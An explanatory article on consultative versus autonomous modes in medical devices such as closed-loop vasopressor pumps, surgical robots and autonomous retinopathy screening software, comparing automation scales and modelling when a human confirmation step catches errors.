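# Human confirmation and autonomous operation in medical devices

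## Who proposes, who decides and who acts in a medical device

Many medical devices do more than measure a patient or deliver a treatment. An infusion pump can work out a new drug rate from a blood-pressure reading, a ventilator can change the oxygen a patient breathes, and imaging software can mark a suspected tumour on a scan. A device works in consultative mode if it proposes an action and does nothing until a person accepts the proposal. It works in autonomous mode if it chooses and carries out an action without anyone approving that action, whether or not anyone is watching. The mode is also supervised if someone is watching and can stop the action.

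The choice of mode matters because devices make mistakes, and a clinician who has to approve each action can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. How often clinicians actually catch these mistakes has to be measured.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has septic shock, an infection so severe that blood pressure drops too low to supply the organs. A catheter in an artery feeds a bedside monitor, which shows the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A pump delivers norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidelines for septic shock that give an initial target of 65 mmHg, within about 5 either way. The patient's pressure has slipped to 58 while the pump runs at 8 micrograms a minute.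 Someone or something now has to sense the pressure, propose a new rate, decide whether to use it, act on the decision, and monitor the result.

### One pump, run four ways

In ordinary care, the monitor takes the reading and the pump delivers the drug, but the nurse sets every rate. The nurse reads 58 on the monitor, decides on 10 micrograms a minute, enters it into the pump and comes back to check. This is slow. Sriram and colleagues cite intensive care nurses who followed detailed instructions, changing the dose every minute or two, and still needed a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal.

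If the monitor is connected to an algorithm that calculates the rate, the screen might show a suggestion of 10. The pump stays at 8 until the nurse accepts the suggestion, refuses it or enters another number. This pause is a confirmation step, a point at which the device cannot continue until an operator responds. If the nurse is busy at another bed, the pressure stays low in the meantime.

Without the pause, the pump moves to 10 by itself and recalculates a few seconds later. The nurse no longer decides on each change, but watches the trend for problems and can stop the pump or take over.

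Finally, a device that works unattended must also do the monitoring, including detecting its own faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control (*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, 2023). For a blood-pressure pump, Sriram and colleagues suggest a fixed rate within set limits and loud alarms. They also point out that a clinician must be close enough to hear current pump alarms, because pumps do not routinely send messages to staff elsewhere.

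| Arrangement | Senses | Proposes | Decides | Acts | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse sets every rate | Monitor | Nurse | Nurse | Pump, at the nurse's setting | Nurse |
| Device suggests and waits (consultative) | Monitor | Algorithm | Nurse | Pump, after acceptance | Nurse |
| Device adjusts, nurse can stop it (autonomous, supervised) | Monitor | Algorithm | Algorithm | Pump | Nurse, helped by alarms |
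| Device works unattended (autonomous) | Monitor | Algorithm | Algorithm | Pump | Device |

*Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* (2022) describes an experiment in which an algorithm chose both the vasopressor rate and the fluid doses for pigs in shock. The algorithm kept them out of low blood pressure about 85% of the time. Two pigs died. One may have had a more severe injury because of departures from the protocol, and the other died suddenly of an unclear cause.

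Even an unattended pump usually works towards a target that a person chose. In *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten systems for giving intravenous fluids and found none that set its own target.

A common shorthand names these arrangements by the person's position. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a figure from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society, describes a human as in the loop when the person reviews and approves before any action. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts independently and steps in if necessary. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without human review. In the pump example, these are the suggestion that waits for approval, the pump that the nurse can stop, and the unattended pump.

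Each action has its own mode, so one machine or one bedside can have several. *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 38 surgical patients. In the computer-assisted half, a closed loop adjusted norepinephrine automatically while a decision-support system advised on fluids. The question of whether that set-up was "autonomous" has no single answer. For this reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends that developers report separately who sets goals, who approves high-risk actions and who can override. Formal scales of automation are meant to rank such differences.

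### How the loop closes

In closed-loop control, a sensor measures the patient, an algorithm compares the reading with a target, and the device adjusts treatment accordingly. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. The part that delivers the treatment, here the pump, is called the actuator.

The algorithm can be a short list of if-then rules or something more elaborate. Sriram and colleagues used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type that has run air conditioning and cruise control for decades. Write e(t) for the shortfall at time t, the target minus the measured pressure. The output u(t), which sets the infusion rate, is then

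u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

The proportional term grows with the present shortfall. The integral term adds up past shortfalls, so a patient who responds weakly to the drug gets more of it. The derivative term follows the rate of change and reduces the output when the pressure is already rising fast towards the target. The three constants set the weight of each term. In the computer simulation, Kp was 0.3 and Ki was 0.014, so a steady shortfall of 7 mmHg adds 2.1 units of output immediately through the proportional term and about 5.9 through the integral term after sixty one-second cycles.

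In simulations, such control can be very tight. The *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes work by Rinehart and coworkers, who gave their controller a target of 70 mmHg with a tolerance of 5 mmHg either way. Across 250 simulated cases, blood pressure was in range 99.5% of the time when the patient was stable and 88.6% of the time when it varied.

But the controller regulates the measured blood pressure, which can be wrong. If the sensor reads 10 mmHg low, a well-tuned pump with a target of 65 mmHg will hold the patient at 75 while the screen shows 65.

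Only some closed loops treat the patient in this sense. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes loops that control a variable of the device from those that control a variable of the patient. A ventilator that keeps its oxygen mix at the percentage the clinician chose is controlling a device variable, and the clinician still makes the treatment decision. If the ventilator instead changes the mix in response to the patient's blood oxygen, it has taken over part of that decision.

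Avital and colleagues note that consultative and autonomous pumps can use virtually the same controller algorithms, and that a developer can make a consultative pump fully autonomous by removing the requirement for approval. An error in the rate the algorithm suggests would be the same in both versions, but who could stop it, and when, would differ.

### One arrangement, many names

"Consultative mode" is a descriptive label. The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices defines automation bias, complacency and fallback mode, but its list of definitions does not include consultative mode. Other sources use different names for it.

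Avital and colleagues classify semi-autonomous systems by what is missing. A decision-support system may lack the link to the sensor or the actuator, so the nurse has to type in the pressure or set the suggested rate by hand. A "human-in-loop" system, or "provider-in-loop" in medical settings, has every link in place and needs only the clinician's approval. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026) uses "advisor-type" for software whose suggestions a physician adopts or rejects, and "collaborative" for a category that includes intensive care systems whose devices act after the physician confirms. "Advisory" is another common name. In each case a person must act before the treatment proceeds, but copying a rate by hand allows copying errors that pressing "accept" does not.

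Some vocabularies use criteria other than who gives approval. The US billing codes for medical services, for example, sort software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that the category depends on how much work the machine does relative to the physician.

The word "autonomous" is also used inconsistently. Goldman (2023), in *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, complains that people often use it interchangeably with "automation". Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official, applies it to devices that perform tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. Agler's examples range from self-adjusting insulin pumps to imaging systems that help identify abnormalities, though many such imaging systems leave every treatment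 decision to the physician.

### Alarms, alerts and overrides

An alarm signals a condition of the patient or the device, such as a pressure below 50 or kinked tubing that has stopped the flow of a drug. An alert warns about an order or setting that someone has just entered. If the nurse types 100 instead of 10, the pump can compare the entry with a stored limit for norepinephrine and show a warning. The roles are then reversed, with the nurse proposing and the device checking.

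A user overrides a device by proceeding despite its warning or by replacing its choice with their own. A nurse who confirms the 100 despite the alert has overridden the device, probably with bad results. A nurse who sees a suggested rate of 10 and enters 9 has also overridden it, perhaps for a good reason. We therefore can't judge the people or the machine from a count of overrides without looking at what each override did.

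### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias can each make a human check ineffective, and writers often treat them as the same. Complacency means checking a device less often or less carefully because one believes it is reliable. Automation bias means accepting a device's output without verifying it, or missing a problem because the device did not flag it.

The patient is now steady at a true pressure of 65. Someone lowers the bed by about 14 centimetres but leaves the pressure transducer, the part that converts pressure into an electrical signal, clipped to its pole. The transducer is now too high relative to the heart, so the screen shows 55. In consultative mode, the device suggests more norepinephrine. The nurse reads the suggestion and accepts it without looking at the transducer or taking a cuff reading. This is an example of automation bias, because the nurse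 was present and paying attention but trusted the output more than it deserved.

In supervised mode the pump raises the rate on its own, and soon the screen shows 65 again. A nurse who has seen the pump run faultlessly for months may now check it every hour instead of every ten minutes and so miss the rise in the rate, which is complacency. Another nurse may still check every ten minutes but see a good number and no alarm, and ignore a drug rate that has risen by half. This is automation bias again, because the nurse missed the problem when nothing flagged it. A stricter schedule of checks would help the first nurse but do little for the second.

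The two habits overlap in practice. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* treats complacency together with loss of situational awareness (the operator's current understanding of the patient and the device). It links over-reliance to errors of omission (failing to act) and commission (acting wrongly). Experiments on complacency try to distinguish these.

### Being present and catching the error

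The detection rate is the share of faulty proposals or actions that the operator catches. It is needed to judge whether the nurse who confirms the consultative pump's suggestions catches errors, because the presence of a confirmation step alone does not show this. Routine records seldom contain it. Suppose a nurse accepts 97 of 100 suggested rates and refuses three. If those three were the only faulty suggestions, the detection rate is 100%. If all three were sound and five of the accepted suggestions were faulty, it is zero. The log of accepted and refused suggestions looks the same in both cases, so someone has to know which suggestions were faulty, either by planting the faults or by reviewing every case afterwards.

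Sensor faults show why neither answer is safe to assume. Sriram and colleagues describe human operators as often the only current safeguard against a miscalibrated transducer, since a clinician may notice that the patient looks well despite a terrible reading. They also report that often only astute clinicians recognise a dampened signal. Among 10,518 events in a voluntary anaesthesia reporting database, 27 involved failures of arterial pressure equipment, and six of those came from a transducer at the wrong height. One patient had unrecognised low blood pressure and multiple organ failure. These voluntary reports show that people sometimes miss the fault, but they cannot give a detection rate, because nobody counts the transducers that nurses correct without filing a report.

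The case for confirmation rests on judgement and accountability. A clinician can consider things that no pressure sensor measures, and in its *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026), AMIA recommends that people with the right knowledge make the final clinical choices. Agler warns that an autonomous machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. But AMIA also calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and holds that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has so little information at that moment.

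The arguments for autonomy are speed, consistency and reduced workload. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) pooled small randomised trials in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*. They found that closed-loop pumps kept patients in the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than manual adjustment did, and that patients spent about 18 points less time with low blood pressure. Adverse events did not differ significantly, and most of the trials lasted only a few hours.

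Those trials compared the closed loop with clinicians who adjusted the drug by hand, not with a pump that calculated the same rate and waited for approval. They therefore do not show how much of the gain a confirmation step would lose or how many errors it would prevent.

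## How consultative and autonomous modes are told apart

Before running a trial to compare a pump that waits for approval with one that does not, researchers would have to define the difference. They have tried to do so since the 1970s, mostly with scales that grade a machine's level of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting is done by the machine and how much by the person. The same device often gets different grades on different scales, and some scales leave unclear whether anyone approves an action before it happens.

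### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. The scale lists ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer.

| Level | Division of work | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and the computer only carries it out | Nothing happens |
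| 2 | The computer works out the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
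| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The action goes ahead if the computer so decides |

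The border between consultative and autonomous mode falls between Levels 5 and 6. At Level 5, a norepinephrine pump that has calculated a rise from 8 to 10 micrograms a minute stays at 8 until the nurse accepts the change. At Level 6, it announces the change and makes it unless the nurse objects. The two screens could look almost identical, but if the nurse is at another bed, only the Level 6 pump raises the dose.

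The rest of the scale is less useful for telling the two modes apart. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports after acting, so a wrong dose would reach the patient equally fast at all three. A single scale also implies that every increase in automation takes some control away from the person, which critics have disputed. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

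*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. It rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The consultative pump and the autonomous pump have the same rating on three of the four, since both read the pressure, calculate a rate and drive the infusion without help. They differ only in how far the decision is automated. If a nurse has to type the suggested rate into a separate pump, the device also rates low on carrying out the decision.

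Parasuraman and colleagues also reworded the ten levels. At Level 6 in the 1978 version, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action. In the 2000 version, it allows the person "a restricted time to veto". That could mean ten minutes or ten seconds, but a nurse two rooms away could veto the action only if given the longer time.

Neither set of functions includes monitoring what happens after the action. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, included monitoring in IEC TR 60601-4-1, its 2017 technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) summarises the report's recommendation to describe a system by four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it.

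This scheme separates the consultative, supervised and unattended versions of the blood pressure pump by who selects the rate and who monitors it, but not by how well they do so. A nurse who glances at the pump once an hour and one who never leaves the bedside both count as monitoring.

### Six levels for medical robots

Carmakers had a published scale of driving automation by 2016, and robotics researchers wanted an equivalent for medicine. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels:

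- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands, including commands it scales down to finer movements.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the robot gives mechanical guidance while the person keeps continuous control.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the person starts a specific task and the robot performs it. A surgeon might indicate where a row of stitches should go, then monitor the robot as it sews.
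- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the system generates strategies, and the person chooses among them or approves one that the system has selected.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation with no human needed. Yang and colleagues placed this in the realm of science fiction.

Most surgical robots cleared in the United States are at Level 1, where approval is hardly an issue. The scale is confusing at Level 3. A person approves the robot's strategy, as in a consultative mode, but Yang and colleagues add that such a robot can perform its task without close oversight. Their other example at Level 3 is a powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's desire to move and adjusts without the wearer's direct attention, so nobody approves the adjustments. A buyer who knows only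 that a device is Level 3 therefore can't tell whether a person has to approve anything.

Later versions of the scale changed the labels. Nagy and Haidegger list a six-grade scale that calls Level 3 "supervised autonomy", although this level depends less on the surgeon's supervision than Level 2 does. They describe supervision as essential at Level 2, because the surgeon must recognise and resolve any adverse event. From Level 3 upwards, the robot must recognise the event itself and either handle it or request a handover.

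Two additional scales rate the complexity of the task and of the surroundings. A robot that moves pegs around a rigid training board by itself has the same autonomy grade as one that stitches living tissue by itself, even though the tissue can bleed and shift.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) separates consultative from autonomous modes more clearly, between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 software recommends actions for explicit approval but carries out none of them. A Level 3 system carries out a predefined task after the clinician starts it, with mandatory checkpoints before any irreversible step. For example, software that plans a dental implant is at Level 2, and a robot that helps place the implant along the approved path is at Level 3. Shujaat grades each function separately, so a product that does both has two grades. The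 framework is one author's proposal, without empirical validation or formal consensus.

### Fluid systems, with and without the approval

Developers of automatic fluid systems mostly call the modes decision support, provider-in-loop and full closed loop instead of numbering them. Removing the approval requirement turns a provider-in-loop system into a full closed loop. A decision-support system with no link to the pump needs new hardware first, because it can only display the suggested dose.

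A design can also change from autonomous to consultative. Avital and colleagues report that the designers of Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, a system for giving fluids during surgery, originally planned a complete closed loop. The marketed product suggests a dose of fluid, and the clinician decides whether to give it.

The two versions can share an algorithm, but the approval step adds a delay that changes how the algorithm behaves. In the blood pressure controller described earlier, the integral term adds 0.014 units of output per second for every mmHg of shortfall. If the pressure stays 7 mmHg too low and the nurse takes five minutes to respond, the integral term grows by 7 × 0.014 × 300, or 29.4 units, while the proportional term contributes only 2.1. The nurse returns to a far larger suggestion than the one first displayed, mainly because nobody was there to accept the first one. A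 developer can prevent this by freezing the integral term while a suggestion is pending. Even so, a good result from the closed loop does not show that the version with approval would perform as well, or vice versa.

Avital and colleagues also graded systems on a four-step scale that has little to do with approval. Control is fully manual at Level 1, the clinician sets the target at Level 2, and the system sets the target at Level 3. At Level 4, the system also chooses the type of therapy and when to start or stop it. A pump that changes its rate every few seconds without confirmation gets no higher than Level 2 if a clinician set the target. The same pump would be at Level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

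### The FDA's activity axis

The newest scheme is in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices built on generative AI, software that produces text and other open-ended output. The paper suggests rating each function of a device on two axes: what the function does, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

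*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides the activity axis into four steps: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with supervision by a health professional, and fully autonomous. Scoring a patient's risk of heart disease is non-directive. Telling the patient to seek emergency care is action-directing. Software takes an action itself when, for example, it starts a clinical order.

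*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives more of the FDA paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high, even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. These last two functions are equally autonomous, so the difference in their ranking comes from the consequences axis.

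The difference between informing and directing is one of degree. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot can also go from informing to directing within one conversation, starting with general facts about insulin and ending with a dose.

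Approval before an action has no obvious place among the four steps. Software that drafts a drug order and holds it until a doctor clicks "sign" could count as action-directing, because the doctor takes the decisive step, or as action-taking under supervision, because the software places the order. A system that places the order immediately while a doctor watches would also count as action-taking under supervision. The difference between the two designs matters to device makers because they fail differently when the doctor is busy.

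Lenz compares the axes to the usual method of rating device risks by probability and severity, reasoning that oversight decreases as a function approaches full autonomy, so a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the overseer catches wrong outputs, and a function's position on the axis does not show how often the overseer catches them.

The FDA states that its discussion paper is for discussion only, is neither draft nor final guidance, and does not propose any change in how the agency regulates these devices. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the paper does not link positions on the grid to the existing device classes or to specific amounts of evidence.

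### Advising a reader or issuing the result

Diagnostic software only produces findings; it doesn't deliver drugs or move instruments. Much of it advises a human reader. For example, a program might circle a suspicious area on a mammogram before a radiologist examines the image and writes the report. If the program misses a tumour, the radiologist may still see it.

Software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes, was the first that did not need a clinician to interpret images. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary primary care clinic. If it detects more than mild disease, it returns an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it returns a negative result with advice to screen again in 12 months.

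The authorisation was based on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal imaging took the photographs after a short training course. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results.

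Among the 819 participants whose data could be fully analysed, the software identified 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both results exceeded the thresholds set in advance, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. If a clinic screened 1,000 people of whom 240 had the disease, roughly the proportion in the trial, the software would miss about 31 of the 240 and refer about 71 people unnecessarily.

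No reader would notice the mistake for the 31 patients the software missed, and the advice to come back in a year could delay their treatment. But because nobody reviews the software's results, the figures describe exactly what patients would get. When software advises a radiologist, the program's accuracy alone is not enough, and researchers have to test the two together. The trial had no group in which a clinician checked the software's results, so it can't show how many of the misses such a check would have caught.

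The company behind the device has since renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and markets the software as LumineticsCore. The FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, which also issue results without a human reader.

Is this software autonomous? Three of the schemes give different answers, partly because there are two actions to grade. (The FDA's axis is meant for generative AI, which IDx-DR is not, but its categories are general enough to try.)

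| Scheme | Issuing the screening result | Referring the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7: the software does the job and reports it | Level 4: the software selects an action that a person may or may not carry out |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | The software generates, selects and executes; no reader monitors each result | The software generates the option; the clinician selects and executes it |
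| FDA activity axis | No separate grade, because a result is information | Action-directing, the second of four steps |

The schemes differ most in how they classify a diagnosis. On the FDA's axis, a diagnosis counts as information given to a person, so a program that entirely replaces the human reader can rank below one that sends a routine order under supervision. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the diagnosis can count as a completed task and rank near the top. Under the IEC functions, either classification is possible, depending on which action the assessor chooses to describe.

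The US billing codes treat diagnosis as work and classify this kind of screening as autonomous. They divide autonomous software into three levels according to what happens after it reaches a conclusion. At the lowest level, a physician must act before anything is done about the conclusion. At the highest, the software starts managing the patient, and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. The lowest and highest levels again differ in whether the physician has to approve or veto, but at a later step in the patient's care.

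The retinopathy software's result is therefore autonomous, and its referral is consultative. Someone who sees only the word "autonomous" might think the software treats patients, while someone who sees "action-directing" might think a clinician has looked at the images.

### Boundary cases

A good first test of any confirmation step is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the action does not go ahead, the mode is consultative. Four common designs show where this test works and where it is not enough on its own.

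A pump might display a new rate with the "accept" button already highlighted, so that pressing Enter confirms it. The mode is still consultative because the pump waits for confirmation. But refusing takes more effort than accepting, and a nurse could press Enter without reading the number. This design gets the same grade on the scales as one that requires the nurse to type in the rate.

The grade changes if the doctor accepts the software's recommendation in the same step as something else. Suppose an electronic form has ten orders, nine that the doctor chose and one that the software added with its box already ticked. Signing the form to place the nine also places the tenth, unless the doctor unticks it. For that order, the design works like a veto, even though the doctor signed the form.

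With approval by timeout, an infusion pump shows the new rate and a 30-second countdown, then makes the change unless the nurse refuses. This is Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and therefore autonomous. It is also supervised if a nurse is watching, but if the nurse is absent, every change goes ahead, right or wrong. The pump would be consultative if the suggestion expired after 30 seconds and the rate stayed where it was, because silence would then count as refusal. That is not necessarily safer, since a patient whose blood pressure is falling may need the change.

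A surgeon may approve a path for a whole row of stitches, which the robot then sews without waiting for approval between them. The planning is consultative, but each stitch is autonomous because the surgeon can only stop the robot. How much this matters depends on what the plan fixed in advance. If it specified every stitch and nothing has moved, the surgeon has in effect seen each action beforehand. If the tissue shifts and the robot calculates new positions, the robot is no longer doing what the surgeon approved.

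Setting a target for a pump is an extreme case of this. A doctor who enters 65 mmHg has approved the goal but none of the hundreds of rates the pump may use to reach it. One remedy is to renew the approval when circumstances change. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that robots slow down, stop, prompt for confirmation or hand back control when sensor data conflict or the task moves beyond its predefined boundary. Checkpoints before irreversible steps, as in the dental scale, also help because each approval covers less of the work.

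Suppose the suggested rate goes to a doctor's phone without the pressure trace, and the doctor can't examine the patient. The pump is consultative by the first test because it waits for the doctor's approval, but the doctor has almost no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

If the doctor accepts 97% of suggestions regardless of whether they are right, the detection rate is 3%. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions were faulty, the doctor would stop one or two of them and refuse about 28 sound ones. The patient would probably be better off without this confirmation step, although the records would show a doctor's approval for every dose given.

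Users sometimes can't judge the evidence even when it is on the screen. Hall Render reports that the FDA's paper highlights functions that measure something, process a signal or analyse a sample, because users may have no independent way of knowing whether the output is correct. Patients may likewise be unable to check many kinds of advice. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, links this concern to the existing US rule on decision-support software, which considers whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A device can therefore wait for approval every time without giving the person the means to judge whether to refuse.

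## What a confirmation step can catch

Suppose the blood pressure pump has suggested raising norepinephrine from 8 to 10 micrograms a minute and is waiting for the nurse to confirm. The nurse's chance of stopping a bad suggestion depends on what the screen displays, what else the nurse can find out, how long there is to decide, the downsides of refusing, and what the pump does after a refusal. A serious gap in any one of these can keep the confirmation step from catching anything, even if the pump always waits for an answer.

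### Inside one confirmation

If the screen shows only "10" and an "accept" button, the nurse can catch little more than a rate that would be absurd for any patient. If it also shows the current rate, the pressure and its recent trend, the nurse can spot a rise that makes no sense for this patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. Poor interfaces, badly presented cues and too little time make people miss them.

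If the transducer is at the wrong height, however, the pressure, the trend and the suggested rate are all wrong. Without evidence from outside the loop, such as a cuff reading, the person approving the rate can only check whether it follows from the transducer's reading.

Collecting the evidence takes time. Ten seconds is enough to read two numbers but not to measure blood pressure with a cuff. Some tasks allow no useful pause. *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, which may be safer without a person in real-time control. The chapter recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of the results instead.

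Refusing also takes the nurse time and effort. If accepting takes one press but refusing means typing a reason and phoning a doctor, a busy nurse will probably accept a doubtful suggestion and refuse only a terrible one.

After a refusal, the pump might hold the rate at 8, prompt for another number, or recalculate and suggest 10 again five seconds later. A patient with a pressure of 58 needs some treatment, so refusing without an alternative is hardly an option. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied a similar choice with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six available, depending on the group.

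Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejection could not resolve the emergency, which made it a "pseudo-choice". The group with only one available action decided fastest and crashed least, but this result depended on the simulated AI leaving the correct action available, which it did in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash. If it had left only a wrong action, these participants could not have chosen the right one.

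### Five forms of confirmation

Designers can ask for confirmation in several ways, and each exposes different errors.

| Form | What the operator does | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to proceed | Presses a key to accept what is on the screen | Values that look wrong to someone who reads them | Plausible wrong values, and everything if the operator presses from habit |
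| Re-enter the value | Types the number again | Typing slips, and a mismatch with the written order | A wrong order, or a device that does something other than what it displays |
| Hold to run | Keeps a pedal or switch pressed while the device moves | Visible trouble during the movement | Faults that are invisible or faster than the operator's reaction |
| Veto window | Objects before a countdown ends | The same errors as press to proceed, if someone is watching | Everything, if nobody is |
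| Approve a plan | Reviews the whole sequence before it starts | A wrong target, side or route | Changes after approval, and faults in carrying out the plan |

Re-entry is stronger than pressing a key only if the number comes from somewhere else. A nurse who types "10" from the doctor's written order may discover that the screen shows 100. A nurse who copies the number from the line above has checked nothing except their own typing. (Hospitals apply the same idea when they have a second nurse check a dose independently.)

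With hold-to-run control, the operator confirms continuously by holding down a control such as a pedal. Letting go stops the device, which also protects the patient if the operator walks away or faints. The protection is limited by the operator's reaction time. A tool moving at 10 millimetres a second travels 5 millimetres in the half second someone might need to notice a problem and release the pedal. That distance is tolerable when a robot arm is moving into place above the patient, but not when a tool is inside an eye.

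Plan approval gives people the most time to check. A surgeon can compare the plan with the scan, ask a colleague and return to it the next day. Approval is therefore well suited to catching large errors of judgement, such as operating on the wrong side, but it can't catch errors that arise after the first cut. Because different forms of confirmation catch different errors, a robot could require both an approved plan and a pedal that the surgeon holds down while the robot carries out the plan.

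### What confirmation costs and saves

A simple model can show when a confirmation step is worth having. Let p be the share of the device's proposals that are faulty, d the detection rate, and f the false-refusal rate, meaning the share of good proposals that the operator refuses. H is the harm from a faulty action that gets through, C the cost of refusing a good one, and D the cost of the delay, which every proposal incurs. The expected loss per action is then

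p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fC + D

Suppose a device makes 10,000 proposals, and an operator catches 40% of the faulty ones and refuses 1% of the good ones.

| | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 100 | 10 |
| Faulty proposals refused | 40 | 4 |
| Faulty proposals that pass | 60 | 6 |
| Good proposals refused | 99 | 100 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 29% | 4% |

When the device becomes ten times more reliable, the operator prevents a tenth as many errors but refuses as many correct proposals as before. When only 0.1% of the device's proposals are wrong (p = 0.1%), 96% of the proposals the operator refuses are correct.

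Without a confirmation step, the loss is pH, so confirmation is worthwhile only if pdH is greater than (1 − p)fC + D. If we ignore delay, a missed error has to be about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongly refused action when p = 1%, and 25 times as harmful when p = 0.1%.

Delay can do more harm than false refusals because it affects all 10,000 proposals. Suppose a missed error does 100 units of harm, a false refusal 1 unit and each delay 0.1. At p = 1%, confirmation prevents 4,000 units of harm and causes about 1,100. At p = 0.1%, it prevents only 400 and still causes about 1,100, so patients as a group would be better off without it. These values are invented, and for a device that could kill with one wrong action, the harm from a missed error (H) might be large enough to justify confirmation at either error rate.

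The model also assumes that refusing a faulty proposal has no downside and that all errors are equally harmful. If the errors operators catch are mostly large ones, such as 100 instead of 10, catching 40% of errors could prevent much more than 40% of the harm.

### Detection when errors are rare

The second column of the table keeps d at 40%, which is probably too generous, because people become less willing to report what they are searching for when it is rare. In a laboratory experiment cited in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

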